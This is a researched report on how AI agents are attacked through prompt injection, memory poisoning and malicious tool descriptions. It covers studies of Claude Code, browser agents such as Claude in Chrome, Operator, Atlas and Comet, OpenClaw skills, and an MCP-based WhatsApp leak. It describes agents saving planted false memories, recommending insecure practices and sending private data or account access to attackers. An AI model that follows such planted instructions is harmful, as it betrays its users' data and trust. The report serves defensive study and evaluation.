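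The planted notes presented insecure habits as project requirements. Cisco then asked the agent where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a paid service. The agent recommended writing it into the shared source code, offered to set up the files, and gave no warning. The effect persisted in every project and after restarts.

Claude Code followed the notes so readily partly because the version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt, so the model gave them the authority of standing instructions. In version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped putting users' memories in the system prompt. Cisco considers this a significant reduction in the risk but gives no before-and-after figures.

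The attack began when a user let the agent install software that a hostile project required. That software rewrote the files directly, without the model saving anything, so training a model to be careful about what it saves cannot prevent this kind of attack. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including programs running under it, and that users are responsible for checking the software they bring in.

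That is a conventional position, because a malicious program with a user's permissions can already read and change the user's files. It is harder to defend when the agent itself offers to install the software, as Claude did in Cisco's test. A malicious program can still rewrite the notes, though they now have less influence.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler warned that a poisoned entry may pass to other users or to subagents (agents that a main agent starts to do part of its work). Each one that reads the entry picks up the error with no sign of where it came from.

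### What the attacker can reach

Published success rates for memory attacks vary widely, partly because researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker can do. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares two well-known attacks. AgentPoison assumes direct access to the agent's memory or knowledge base. MINJA needs no special access, but it assumes the attacker is one of many users who share one memory. Its creators reported that they inserted poisoned entries into memory more than 95% of the time, and that over 70% of attacks then succeeded on most of their datasets.

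Neither assumption fits a personal assistant whose memory serves one person. MINJA would fit a hospital agent that learns from every doctor's questions.

*MemPoison* (2026) measured how much a false entry affects an agent's answers once it is in memory. With clean memories, ten undefended agents answered between 91% and 97% of questions correctly. Poisoned memories moved their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. False entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those typed by a user.

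Pulipaka and colleagues gave their attacker the least access. The attacker could only alter a document that the user would give to the assistant. They could not see or change the memory store, did not know the system prompt, and took no part in later conversations. The researchers searched automatically for attacks that would work across many documents and many false memories, then tested the result on 700 combinations.

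The table shows percentages for the 200 memories meant to change an agent's actions. In the saving test, the model controlled its own memory tool. Separate tests of the later stages began with the entry already in the store, and the final column counts only cases in which the agent had the entry in its context.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it for a related task | Acted on it once retrieved |
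|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude's advantage comes almost entirely from refusing to save the poisoned entry. Once the entry was saved and retrieved, Claude acted on it more than half the time. Multiplying Claude's rates for the three steps gives about 4% for the whole chain, near the bottom of the 3% to 66% range that the researchers reported on related tasks.

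Claude also saved 64.2% of false preferences and beliefs, a much higher rate than for memories aimed at its actions. Across the six models, 41% to 74% of the attacks using false preferences and beliefs worked from start to finish when the later conversation was on a related subject. When the subject was unrelated, at most 1% of them worked, and at most 5% of the attacks on agents' actions did. A planted preference for a supplier is therefore likely to matter when the user is choosing a supplier and hardly ever otherwise, which makes it harder to notice.

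The same model could give very different results in different harnesses. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a harness modelled on ChatGPT, but saved less in those modelled on Claude's and Gemini's products. Claude still resisted memories meant to influence its actions in more permissive harnesses, which Pulipaka and colleagues take as a hint that its safety training helped.

They also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Each assistant saved the false memory in 24 cases. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that these attacks work on real products, but not how often an untested attack would.

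### Whether genuine memories crowd out false ones

Most memory stores in ordinary use contain many genuine entries. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested how such entries affect the MINJA attack, using an agent that looks up hospital records. The attack tried to make the agent return one patient's data when asked about another.

With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with a small Llama model. When the researchers added six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to about 7% and 0%. The agent retrieved only the three entries closest to each question, and these were usually genuine. When it retrieved ten, the success rates rose to 38% and 27%.

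The researchers expect attacks to be harder still in a hospital with millions of records, but that doesn't follow for every memory system. Their system compared entries letter by letter, and they tested it on one pair of patients, using models that are now old. Pulipaka and colleagues also mixed false memories with genuine ones, and a model that chose the relevant entries still retrieved at least 90% of the false ones for related requests. If an assistant puts its whole memory in the context, as ChatGPT does, genuine entries can't keep a false one from being included, though they may still help if they contradict it.

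### Teaching the model what to save

Training a model to ignore instructions in outside content does not reliably stop it from saving false facts. In a study called MEMGHOST, a model with such training still saved false data in 49% of cases, according to Antipov (2026) in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (roughly, "One email, and the AI assistant is already lying to you").

Claude shows a similar gap between noticing an attack and resisting it. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes an April 2026 test in which Rehberger gave Claude Opus 4.7 a manipulated image. Claude saved false facts about the user's name, age and job in five of ten attempts, each time after suspecting an injection or questioning whether it should save the information. Ten attempts with one image can't give a reliable rate, but they show that a model can express suspicion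 in its reasoning and still fail to refuse.

Anthropic also gives Claude written rules for its memory tool, which forbid storing passwords or verbatim commands. Rehberger found it harder to plant lasting instructions than false facts. He had reported the weakness to Anthropic in March. Anthropic closed the report as a safety issue, as OpenAI had done two years earlier. It suggested another address, but he got no answer there.

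Pulipaka and colleagues measured how effective written rules are. Their results table shows the share of false preferences and beliefs that each model saved. In each pair, the first figure is for the original attack and the second is for an attack revised to overcome the defence.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 64.2% | 95.0% |
| Simple rule against saving from outside content | 94.6%, 90.4% | 21.0%, 6.6% | 86.6%, 98.8% |
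| Rule refined by automated search | 1.2%, 15.2% | 0%, 0% | 6.2%, 64.6% |
| Simple rule plus markers around outside content | 1.8%, 2.6% | 0%, 0% | 3.4%, 3.0% |

The combination in the last row seems effective on other models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still saved 68% of the false memories with it. A deployer can easily add such rules to a system prompt, but has to test them on the particular model. Under the simple and refined rules, the models still saved things when users directly asked them to.

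Detectors that read a model's internal activity also did well. Trained on as few as 125 documents, they scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every poisoned document ranks as more suspicious than every clean one. Building such a detector requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has if the model is closed. A detector built for one model scored close to 0.5 on another unless the researchers first aligned the two models' internal representations.

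### Recording where a memory came from

A harness can label each entry as coming from the user, a web page or a tool. Dash and colleagues recommend these labels, along with narrow rules on what the agent may save. They also want memory systems to demote or quarantine entries from untrusted sources. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) notes that OWASP also recommends tracking where entries come from.

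The alternative is to judge an entry by its content, which has worked poorly in tests. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used a model to help score how trustworthy each new entry was. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were poisoned. Every accepted entry had the maximum score, so a stricter threshold would not have helped.

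*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found the same weakness, because a false claim in confident language earns high trust. It therefore takes the lower of two scores:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

If an unknown website scores 0.2 as a source and its claim scores 0.9 for content, the memory entry gets 0.2, and better writing can't raise that score. Any summary the agent makes of the information also keeps the low score. This addresses the problem that an agent's own notes can hide where a claim came from.

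How the memory system uses the label matters as much as having one. *Utility Under Attack* examined systems that add a bonus to an entry's similarity score if its origin is trusted. Suppose a web note has a similarity of 0.80 to the user's question and a trusted note has 0.55. With a bonus of 0.1, the web note still ranks first, even if it is poisoned. With a bonus of 0.3, the trusted note ranks first despite being less relevant, and less relevant trusted notes will also outrank almost any honest web note. The paper concludes that no bonus size was usable for the range of similarities it measured.

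Stricter designs don't let untrusted memories trigger sensitive actions, but users sometimes want the agent to act on untrusted information, such as a restaurant's new address. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* criticises an earlier system, MemLineage, for providing no way to use such information.

Labels would have made little difference in two of the four public cases. The requests that Microsoft found arrived as the user's own message, and the software in Cisco's test wrote to the files directly, so it could have forged any label stored beside them.

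### Confirmation, review and expiry

Rehberger recommends that assistants ask the user before saving anything once they have read untrusted content, and that they limit how many memories they can add at once. ChatGPT and Gemini instead notified the user after saving. Asking first would have immediately exposed the false name and age that Rehberger planted. It would help less against a plausible entry, such as a preference for a certain supplier, and users who are asked often may stop reading the questions. Nobody appears to have published data on how often people reject a planted memory when an assistant asks whether to save it.

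The main assistants let users view and delete stored memories. Microsoft advises people to remove entries they don't recognise and to clear the memory after clicking a suspicious link, but says users may not realise anything is wrong or know how to check. Reviewing memories depends on whether the user can tell a false entry from one the assistant inferred correctly but never mentioned. There is no published success rate for such reviews.

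Habler wants memories to have expiry dates, like passwords and access keys. Expiry would limit how long a poisoned entry can do harm, but it would remove genuine preferences at the same rate. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues built a version in which trust in an entry declines with age. In one run, the system saved no entries, so there was nothing to filter. In the other, the version filtered out none of the 54 poisoned entries. The experiment was too short to test the idea properly.

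Deletion is also harder if other agents have already read the entry or copied it into their own notes. Cleaning up then requires a record of where the information went as well as where it came from.

### What system cards report

No system card is known to report a memory-poisoning rate. Anthropic publishes the most detailed prompt injection results of any developer, but the agent safety summaries in its cards for Claude Opus 5 and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 list only malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection. Customers therefore cannot compare models on this risk from developers' figures, although Pulipaka and colleagues found rates as far apart as 6.5% and 97%.

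Until recently, developers could have used a lack of tests as an excuse. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions. Several now exist, including MemPoison, MemoryDojo and MemSecBench. MemSecBench, which *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) cites, follows a poisoned entry through to its repair.

A single success rate would not be enough because, as *Utility Under Attack* points out, it can't distinguish a memory that resisted an attack from one that the attack made useless. GPT-4o-mini's empty memory, for example, would have earned a perfect score. A useful report would give separate rates for saving, retrieving and acting, name the harness and the attacker's access, and show how well the assistant still remembers what its user told it.

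## Browser agents and OpenClaw: anticipating how a model will be used

To anticipate how a model will be used, its developer has to work out before release what an agent running on it could do, whose text the agent would read, and which of its mistakes would be hard to undo. Anthropic and OpenAI did this for browser agents that they built themselves and could restrict as they liked. Perplexity built a browser agent partly on other companies' models. OpenClaw, which began as one programmer's project, gave models from several developers broad access to people's own computers, and none of those developers controlled its release.

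### Claude in Chrome

A browser agent reads strangers' pages while logged in as its user. Anthropic told NIST that the open web is "an unusually adversarial environment for an agent", so it wanted its most experienced users to try its Chrome extension first. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes the first release, which went to 1,000 Max plan subscribers in August 2025. Anthropic asked for testers whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

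Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, a hostile email led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. With the safeguards, Claude recognised the email as phishing. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had worked on those four types in particular, so the 11.2% rate is a better guide to attacks it had not prepared for.

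Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without completely reliable protection. The figure comes from an experimental autonomous mode in which Claude rarely asked for confirmation. By default, Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data, so users would have had a chance to stop some of these attacks. But 11.2% was lower than the rate for Anthropic's older computer-use feature, which was already available, so Anthropic was more cautious with the new product than it had been with an existing one that was easier to attack.

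Anthropic also blocked Claude from financial, adult and piracy sites, and let users grant or withdraw access to any other site. It advised against using the extension for legal or medical matters. It then widened access in stages:

| Date | Who could use it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Site permissions, confirmations, blocked categories and early classifiers |
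| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Improved safeguards, scheduled tasks and work across several tabs |
| 18 December 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers | Administrators could disable the extension or choose which sites it may visit |
| 2026 | General release on all paid plans | A classifier checks each action, so users need not approve every one |

A developer learns more about ordinary use than about attacks from a pilot with 1,000 users, because criminals have little reason to target so few people. Even if none of them encountered an attack, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% of users (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 in a million. Anthropic therefore also needed testers to attack the agent.

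Those tests have limits. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company retired its test from the pilot because no attack succeeded against its newest models any more. On a harder replacement, attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards available in November 2025. The safeguards in place when Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers would therefore have done almost nothing against attacks that testers assembled later. Current safeguards hold the rate to between 0% and 0.3% for recent models, but they too have not been tested against the attacks that will come next.

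Anthropic never published a maximum attack success rate that the extension had to meet before each expansion. It said only that it wanted the percentages "much closer to zero". Outsiders can see that the safeguards improved between stages, but they can't check whether a poor result would have delayed an expansion.

### Operator: sorting actions by the harm they could do

OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, in January 2025. Earlier that month, The Decoder (2025) cited a report that worries about prompt injection had delayed the launch. It also noted that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had criticised Anthropic for releasing an agent without proper safeguards.

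OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company planned for the agent's use. Staff listed the tasks people might request and the actions each would involve, then graded them by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Buying shoes, for example, involves searching, checking out and paying. Ordering the wrong pair would be a nuisance, so Operator had to ask before completing a purchase. OpenAI judged trading shares too risky and had Operator refuse.

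It also considered whether harm might come from a user's harmful request, a mistake by the model, or a hostile website. Several safeguards covered more than one of these. For example, asking the user to confirm an email before sending it can catch both a wrong address and an injection.

| Safeguard | What it did | OpenAI's test result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Turned down high-risk tasks such as bank transactions | Refused 94% of such tasks |
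| Confirmation | Asked before an action with outside effects | Asked in 92% of the cases that called for it |
| Watch mode | Paused on sites such as email when the user became inactive or left the page | None published |
| Injection monitor | Paused when the screen seemed to contain an attack | Caught 99% of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens |

OpenAI tested the model itself on 31 injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no mitigations, 47% with only written instructions, and 23% with all model-level mitigations. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

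After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The quick repair is useful, but 79% is probably closer to how the monitor would do against attacks it had not yet seen. It raised false alarms on only about 0.34% of screens, but if these were independent, a task that took 100 screens would have a 29% chance of at least one needless pause.

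Watch mode gives users a chance to stop a theft from their mailbox, but they must watch the agent do work they had hoped to hand over.

### Atlas: new access and new limits

Operator worked in a remote browser. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a successor that could also run code and read connected services such as Google Drive. In October, OpenAI put the agent inside Atlas, a browser on the user's own computer where the user might already be logged in to dozens of sites.

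OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) lists limits on the browser agent. It could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other applications, and it paused on certain sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching. According to OpenAI's release notes, which Willison quoted, it also had no access to saved passwords and could not read or write ChatGPT's memories, so a hostile page could not use the agent to plant a lasting false memory there. The agent could still use a separate set of "browser memories" about sites the user had visited, if the user had turned them on.

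Users could also run the agent in logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that the agent then ignores existing cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, and enters an account only with the user's specific approval. A hijacked agent in this mode has no access to the user's mailbox. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it doesn't help with tasks that need an account, such as answering email.

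When OpenAI launched Atlas, it warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack. Two days later, Fortune (2025) reported that several people had posted successful prompt injections against the browser.

#### The automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a language model that the company had trained with reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent. The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version.

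OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because the attacks it feared most take many steps, and the method can handle delayed results. An agent making a bank transfer, for example, has to pass through several pages, and the attacker learns only at the end whether the attempt worked. OpenAI reports that the attacker steered agents through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. In one simulated case, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

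Google's automated attacks also revise themselves, but OpenAI's attacker can read the target's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. OpenAI hopes this access and its computing power will let it find weaknesses before criminals do.

OpenAI can use each discovery to train new versions of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed, much as Google does with Gemini. OpenAI had already released one such version to all Atlas users. Engineers also study how each attack unfolded to improve the monitoring, the safety instructions in the context and other safeguards around the model. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can imitate it and put it through the same process.

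OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the December update, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it helped. Developers using this method also still have to anticipate how a model will be used, because the attacker can practise only the harmful outcomes that its trainers reward, in the environments they simulate.

OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad requests such as asking the agent to deal with all their email. This is sound advice, but broad requests are a large part of an agent's appeal.

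Atlas lasted less than a year. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that OpenAI would close it on 9 August 2026 and move agentic browsing to the ChatGPT desktop app. The app's built-in browser can log in to accounts and download files. OpenAI had kept the Atlas agent from downloading files, so the company had to reassess the risk of hostile files.

### Comet: a weakness in the harness

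Perplexity's browser, Comet, is an example of what can happen when the company that builds the harness did not train the model. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a rival browser, describe a weakness they found in Comet. When a user asked Comet to summarise a web page, a stranger's comment on that page could make the agent give away control of the user's Perplexity account. To do this, the agent collected a login code from the user's email, so an attacker can do a lot of harm through a mailbox without ever reaching a bank account.

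Chaikin and Sahib traced the problem to how Comet assembled the context. It passed page content to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Training a model to rank instructions by source does little good if the harness doesn't tell it the source. Perplexity therefore had to make the repair, and it took several attempts:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reported the weakness |
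| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave found the fix incomplete |
| 13 August | Brave's tests suggested that Perplexity had fixed it |
| After 20 August | Having published its findings, Brave found that similar attacks still worked and reported them again |

Brave recommended labelling page content as untrusted, checking each proposed action against the user's request, and always asking the user before sensitive actions. It also wanted browsers to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that nobody turns on an agent with access to their email just by asking for a summary. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

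On 1 October, Brave reported another weakness in Comet, this one involving barely visible text in screenshots. Chaikin and Sahib published it three weeks later in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, along with a similar problem in Fellou, another AI browser. They called indirect injection "a systemic challenge" for such products. Willison pointed out that Brave's account did not make clear whether either company had fixed its browser.

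Brave competes with these companies and was developing its own browsing agent, so it had a commercial reason to publicise their failures. But it published its methods and dates, and Perplexity's first fix shows that the company accepted the original report. Brave's timelines list no reports to the companies that trained the models. A model developer could have made Comet's model less likely to follow odd requests, but it could not have corrected how Comet labelled web pages.

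### OpenClaw: what went wrong

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. He first published it in November 2025 under another name, and it spread quickly in January 2026. People run it on their own computers, connect it to a model of their choice, and send it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can read and change files, run commands, browse the web and keep long-term notes.

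Several of OpenClaw's early problems were ordinary software faults. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), versions before 2026.1.29 could send a secret access token to another address without asking the user. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that a malicious web page could use the token to disable safety controls and run commands on the user's machine. The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation. Li and colleagues note that the attack did not involve the model's behaviour, so training the model would not have stopped it.

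Strangers also published malicious "skills", which are add-on packages of instructions and code. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that more than 230 appeared between 27 January and 1 February, posing as tools for tasks such as trading cryptocurrency. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026) cites an audit by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in OpenClaw's registry, or about 12%. Paubox reports that one researcher contacted the project several times about the problem, and that Steinberger replied that he had too much else to do.

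The damage could be severe because OpenClaw stored passwords and conversation memories in unencrypted files and ran commands without a sandbox unless the user turned one on. The security company NCC Group says that even the sandbox does not protect the user's data, which is often the most valuable thing an agent can reach.

### How much the choice of model mattered

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested the same harness, OpenClaw, with four models, which helps show what a model's developer contributes to security. Malicious instructions in the text of a skill succeeded 75.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet, 40.0% with Gemini, 35.0% with GPT-5.4 and 3.3% with Claude Opus. But when a skill contained a harmful script, at least 77% of attacks succeeded with each model, because the agents mostly ran scripts without inspecting them.

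Attacks on OpenClaw's stored files also often succeeded against all four models. Opus accepted malicious changes to the files that define the agent's identity and rules in 65.4% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did in 96.2%. Once a false fact was in the long-term memory file, the agent later took the harmful action 90.8% of the time on average.

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) found a similar split. Only Claude and Qwen consistently resisted a hidden instruction to send out private settings. When attacks tried to make the agent reach files outside its permitted area, the models refused 17% of the time on average, and Claude, the best of them, refused 33% of the time. These percentages come from a handful of scenarios, but the explanation is plausible: a model judges whether a request seems harmful, and opening a file in the wrong folder often seems innocent.

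Agents are at greater risk when they run on cheaper models that are less resistant to attack. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), which used 205 test cases, attacks succeeded in more categories with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, than with GPT-5.4 mini.

### How OpenClaw and the model developers responded

Model developers appear to have done little publicly about OpenClaw's security specifically. Anthropic asked Steinberger to rename the project, then called Clawdbot, and OpenAI later hired him, but neither step protected existing users. The developers helped mainly through general training that made newer models harder to hijack.

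OpenClaw now relies on that training. Its user guidance, *Prompt injection*, calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" of defence and recommends the newest and strongest models for any agent with tools. It cites the low attack success rates from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, which count only attacks that stayed hidden from the user. The guidance also tells users to keep fixed limits.

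The guidance also suggests having a separate agent without tools read untrusted mail and pass a summary to the main agent, but the summary can still carry the attacker's message. NCC Group proposes a stricter version, in which the reading agent may answer only true or false to a question such as whether an email is urgent, and ordinary code rejects any other answer. At worst, an attacker can then cause an email to be marked wrongly, but the main agent gets much less information from its mail.

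Default settings can also undo the separation. OpenClaw lets every agent message every other agent unless the user restricts it, so a hijacked reader agent could contact the one with the tools. A hobbyist may well miss that setting, though a company's security team might notice it.

### What developers could have foreseen

OpenAI described much of this risk in March 2025, ten months before OpenClaw took its present name. It had let selected outside developers build on the model behind Operator, and it added a section on the risks of doing so to the system card. It expected the model to make more mistakes outside a browser. It also warned that agents would encounter injections in more places, and that a successful injection could do more damage on a customer's own computer.

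OpenAI responded by passing its injection checks on to these customers, supplying a ready-made container for the agent, and advising them to isolate it and review its actions. OpenClaw's users were weakest on these points. But OpenAI had attached the measures to one specialised model, while OpenClaw could use any capable model that calls tools, including models from companies that had never published such a warning.

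In its letter to NIST, Anthropic makes the best argument against expecting much foresight from developers. It predicts agents with "tools and interaction patterns that no one has yet anticipated". A general model has too many possible uses for anyone to list, and nobody in early 2025 could have been expected to foresee a chat-controlled assistant with its own market for skills.

A developer doesn't need to name the product, however. It can list the powers an agent might have and the ways strangers might reach it, then test its model on each:

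| Likely power or exposure | How it appeared in OpenClaw | What a developer could test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' text | Email, web pages and group chats | Whether the model obeys instructions from each source |
| Running commands | Full use of the owner's machine | Whether it leaves its permitted folders |
| Keeping notes | Memory and rule files | Whether it saves false facts or rewrites its own rules |
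| Adding other people's code | Skills | Whether it inspects a script before running it |

Each of these powers already existed in some agent before 2026. Anthropic's advice to ask how much damage a compromised model could do also starts from the model's access rather than the product's purpose.

Testing each power on the list separately can miss failures that occur when powers combine. A model that handles email and commands safely when each is tested separately may fail when an email leads to a command. Testing every combination would take a lot of work. Some facts about OpenClaw were also hard to predict from any list, such as how fast it would spread among people with no security training.

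Anticipating how a model will be used also doesn't give its developer control over that use. A company that hosts its own model receives every request, so it can look for injections no matter which harness the customer uses, but it can't see whether the customer has turned on a sandbox. The developer of an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5 may never see the requests.

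## Third-party tools and the safeguards developers supply

Much of what agents can do depends on tools that other people write, and a tool can change after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, demonstrated the danger in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025), in which an agent leaked its user's WhatsApp messages.

The agent used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the harness, with a written description of each one. The model reads these descriptions to decide when and how to use the tools.

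The user had connected both a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and an attacker's server offering a tool that supplied a fact of the day. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker through the legitimate WhatsApp tool.

### Why approving the tool did not help

The user approved the trivia tool when its description was harmless. The attacker then changed the description, and the harness did not notify the user or request approval again.

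The agent never had to run the trivia tool. The model read the descriptions of all the connected tools together, and the malicious description changed how it used WhatsApp. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, because the attack relied only on the model following what it read.

The user could still have stopped the leak, because Cursor, the code editor in the demonstration, asks for confirmation before each tool call, as does Anthropic's Claude Desktop. But the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and only the start of the message, with the private data out of view.

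Two days later, Invariant added a version of the attack that needed no malicious server. A WhatsApp message to the user was enough to make the agent leak the user's contacts. This was slightly harder to achieve, and Invariant suggested that models trained on an instruction hierarchy may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, developers also need to decide how much authority to give a tool description written by a stranger.

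Invariant gave no success rates, so its tests show that these attacks are possible but not how often they would work. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published six days before the WhatsApp demonstration, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and the automation company Zapier as susceptible to attacks through tool descriptions.

### Asking before acting

A model could prevent such a leak by checking with the user first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

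Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The figures also come from ordinary use, not attacks. In the WhatsApp case, the planted description made the leak look like a normal part of sending a message, so the model would have had little reason to be unsure.

A model can also pause before any action that is hard to undo, even when it is sure. This would have covered the WhatsApp message, because nobody can retrieve data once an attacker has it. The study suggests such pauses could be rare. Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and judged 0.8% irreversible, so an agent that paused only before those would do so about once in 125 actions. An agent that mainly sends messages would pause far more often.

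Anthropic told NIST that models can't identify these actions reliably, because their consequences often depend on information the model doesn't have. For example, deleting a database may be routine on a test system but disastrous on a live one.

Users also approve fewer actions as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupt Claude more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring suits coding mistakes, which users can usually reverse, but it is less useful against data theft because one tool call can send the data before anyone can interrupt.

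### What MCP can and cannot enforce

MCP lets a supplier state in a tool's description that the tool is destructive or its effects are irreversible. The harness or the model can then ask the user before running it. This helps when the supplier is honest, but a malicious supplier can leave the warning out.

Narrow permissions, such as a list of approved recipients, would limit the damage whatever the tool's description contained. Anthropic told NIST that some protocols support such fine-grained limits better than others.

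Anthropic also keeps a directory of tools it has reviewed. Users can add others, and Anthropic advises them to try these in a sandbox before giving them real data. A trial would not have exposed the trivia tool while its description was still harmless, and a review can also miss an attack if the supplier can change the tool later. A harness could guard against this by storing the description the user approved and, if the description changes, blocking the tool until the user approves the new one. But honest suppliers also update their tools, so users would have more approval requests to read.

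In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency concludes that the protocol has spread faster than its security has developed. The table pairs some of the agency's criticisms with its recommendations and includes an assessment of whether each recommendation would have prevented the WhatsApp leak.

| Weakness | Recommendation | Effect on the WhatsApp leak |
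|---|---|---|
| Access controls are optional, and many servers don't check who is connecting | Deny each server any access it doesn't need | Little, because the user had connected both servers deliberately |
| A trusted server can often change what it does without new approval | Be cautious about discovering tools automatically without checks on origin or authorisation | Would help only if the checks covered changed descriptions |
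| One agent can expose information to several servers | Group tools by the sensitivity of their data and keep the groups apart | Would prevent it by keeping the trivia tool away from private messages |
| The protocol doesn't check that messages are intact | Sign messages and give them expiry times | None, because the attacker could sign messages from his own server |
| Many systems keep poor logs or none | Record every tool call with its exact parameters | Would help investigators afterwards |

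The NSA also recommends filtering outgoing connections. A filter that allowed WhatsApp would probably not have stopped this leak, because the data left through WhatsApp.

The agency says the agent exposed messages "without user notice or approval". Invariant says the user did have to approve the message, but the approval box hid the part that mattered. A rule that only required approval would therefore not have been enough.

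An example from the NSA supports Anthropic's point about permissions. The MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, acted with the user's full access, so a compromised tool could read private code and publish it in a public project. Limiting the server to one project would have prevented that without relying on the model's judgement.

### OpenAI's advice and Microsoft's detector

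Model developers publish advice on how deployers can add their own protections. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, an undated guide from the GPT-5 period, advises deployers to keep untrusted text out of developer messages, which carry the deployer's authority.

The guide also recommends passing information between parts of an agent in fixed formats. For example, the part that reads email might return only a date and a category from a short list. This is less strict than the true-or-false answers NCC Group proposed for OpenClaw. OpenAI writes that fixed formats greatly reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

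OpenAI tells deployers to require user approval for every MCP tool operation, including reads. This is stricter than Anthropic's approach and would produce many more approval requests. Approvals were already on in the WhatsApp case, so the quality of the approval box matters as well as the number of requests.

The guide contains no measurements of how well any of this works. It also doesn't mention the link checks OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, so deployers who want a similar control have to find or build one.

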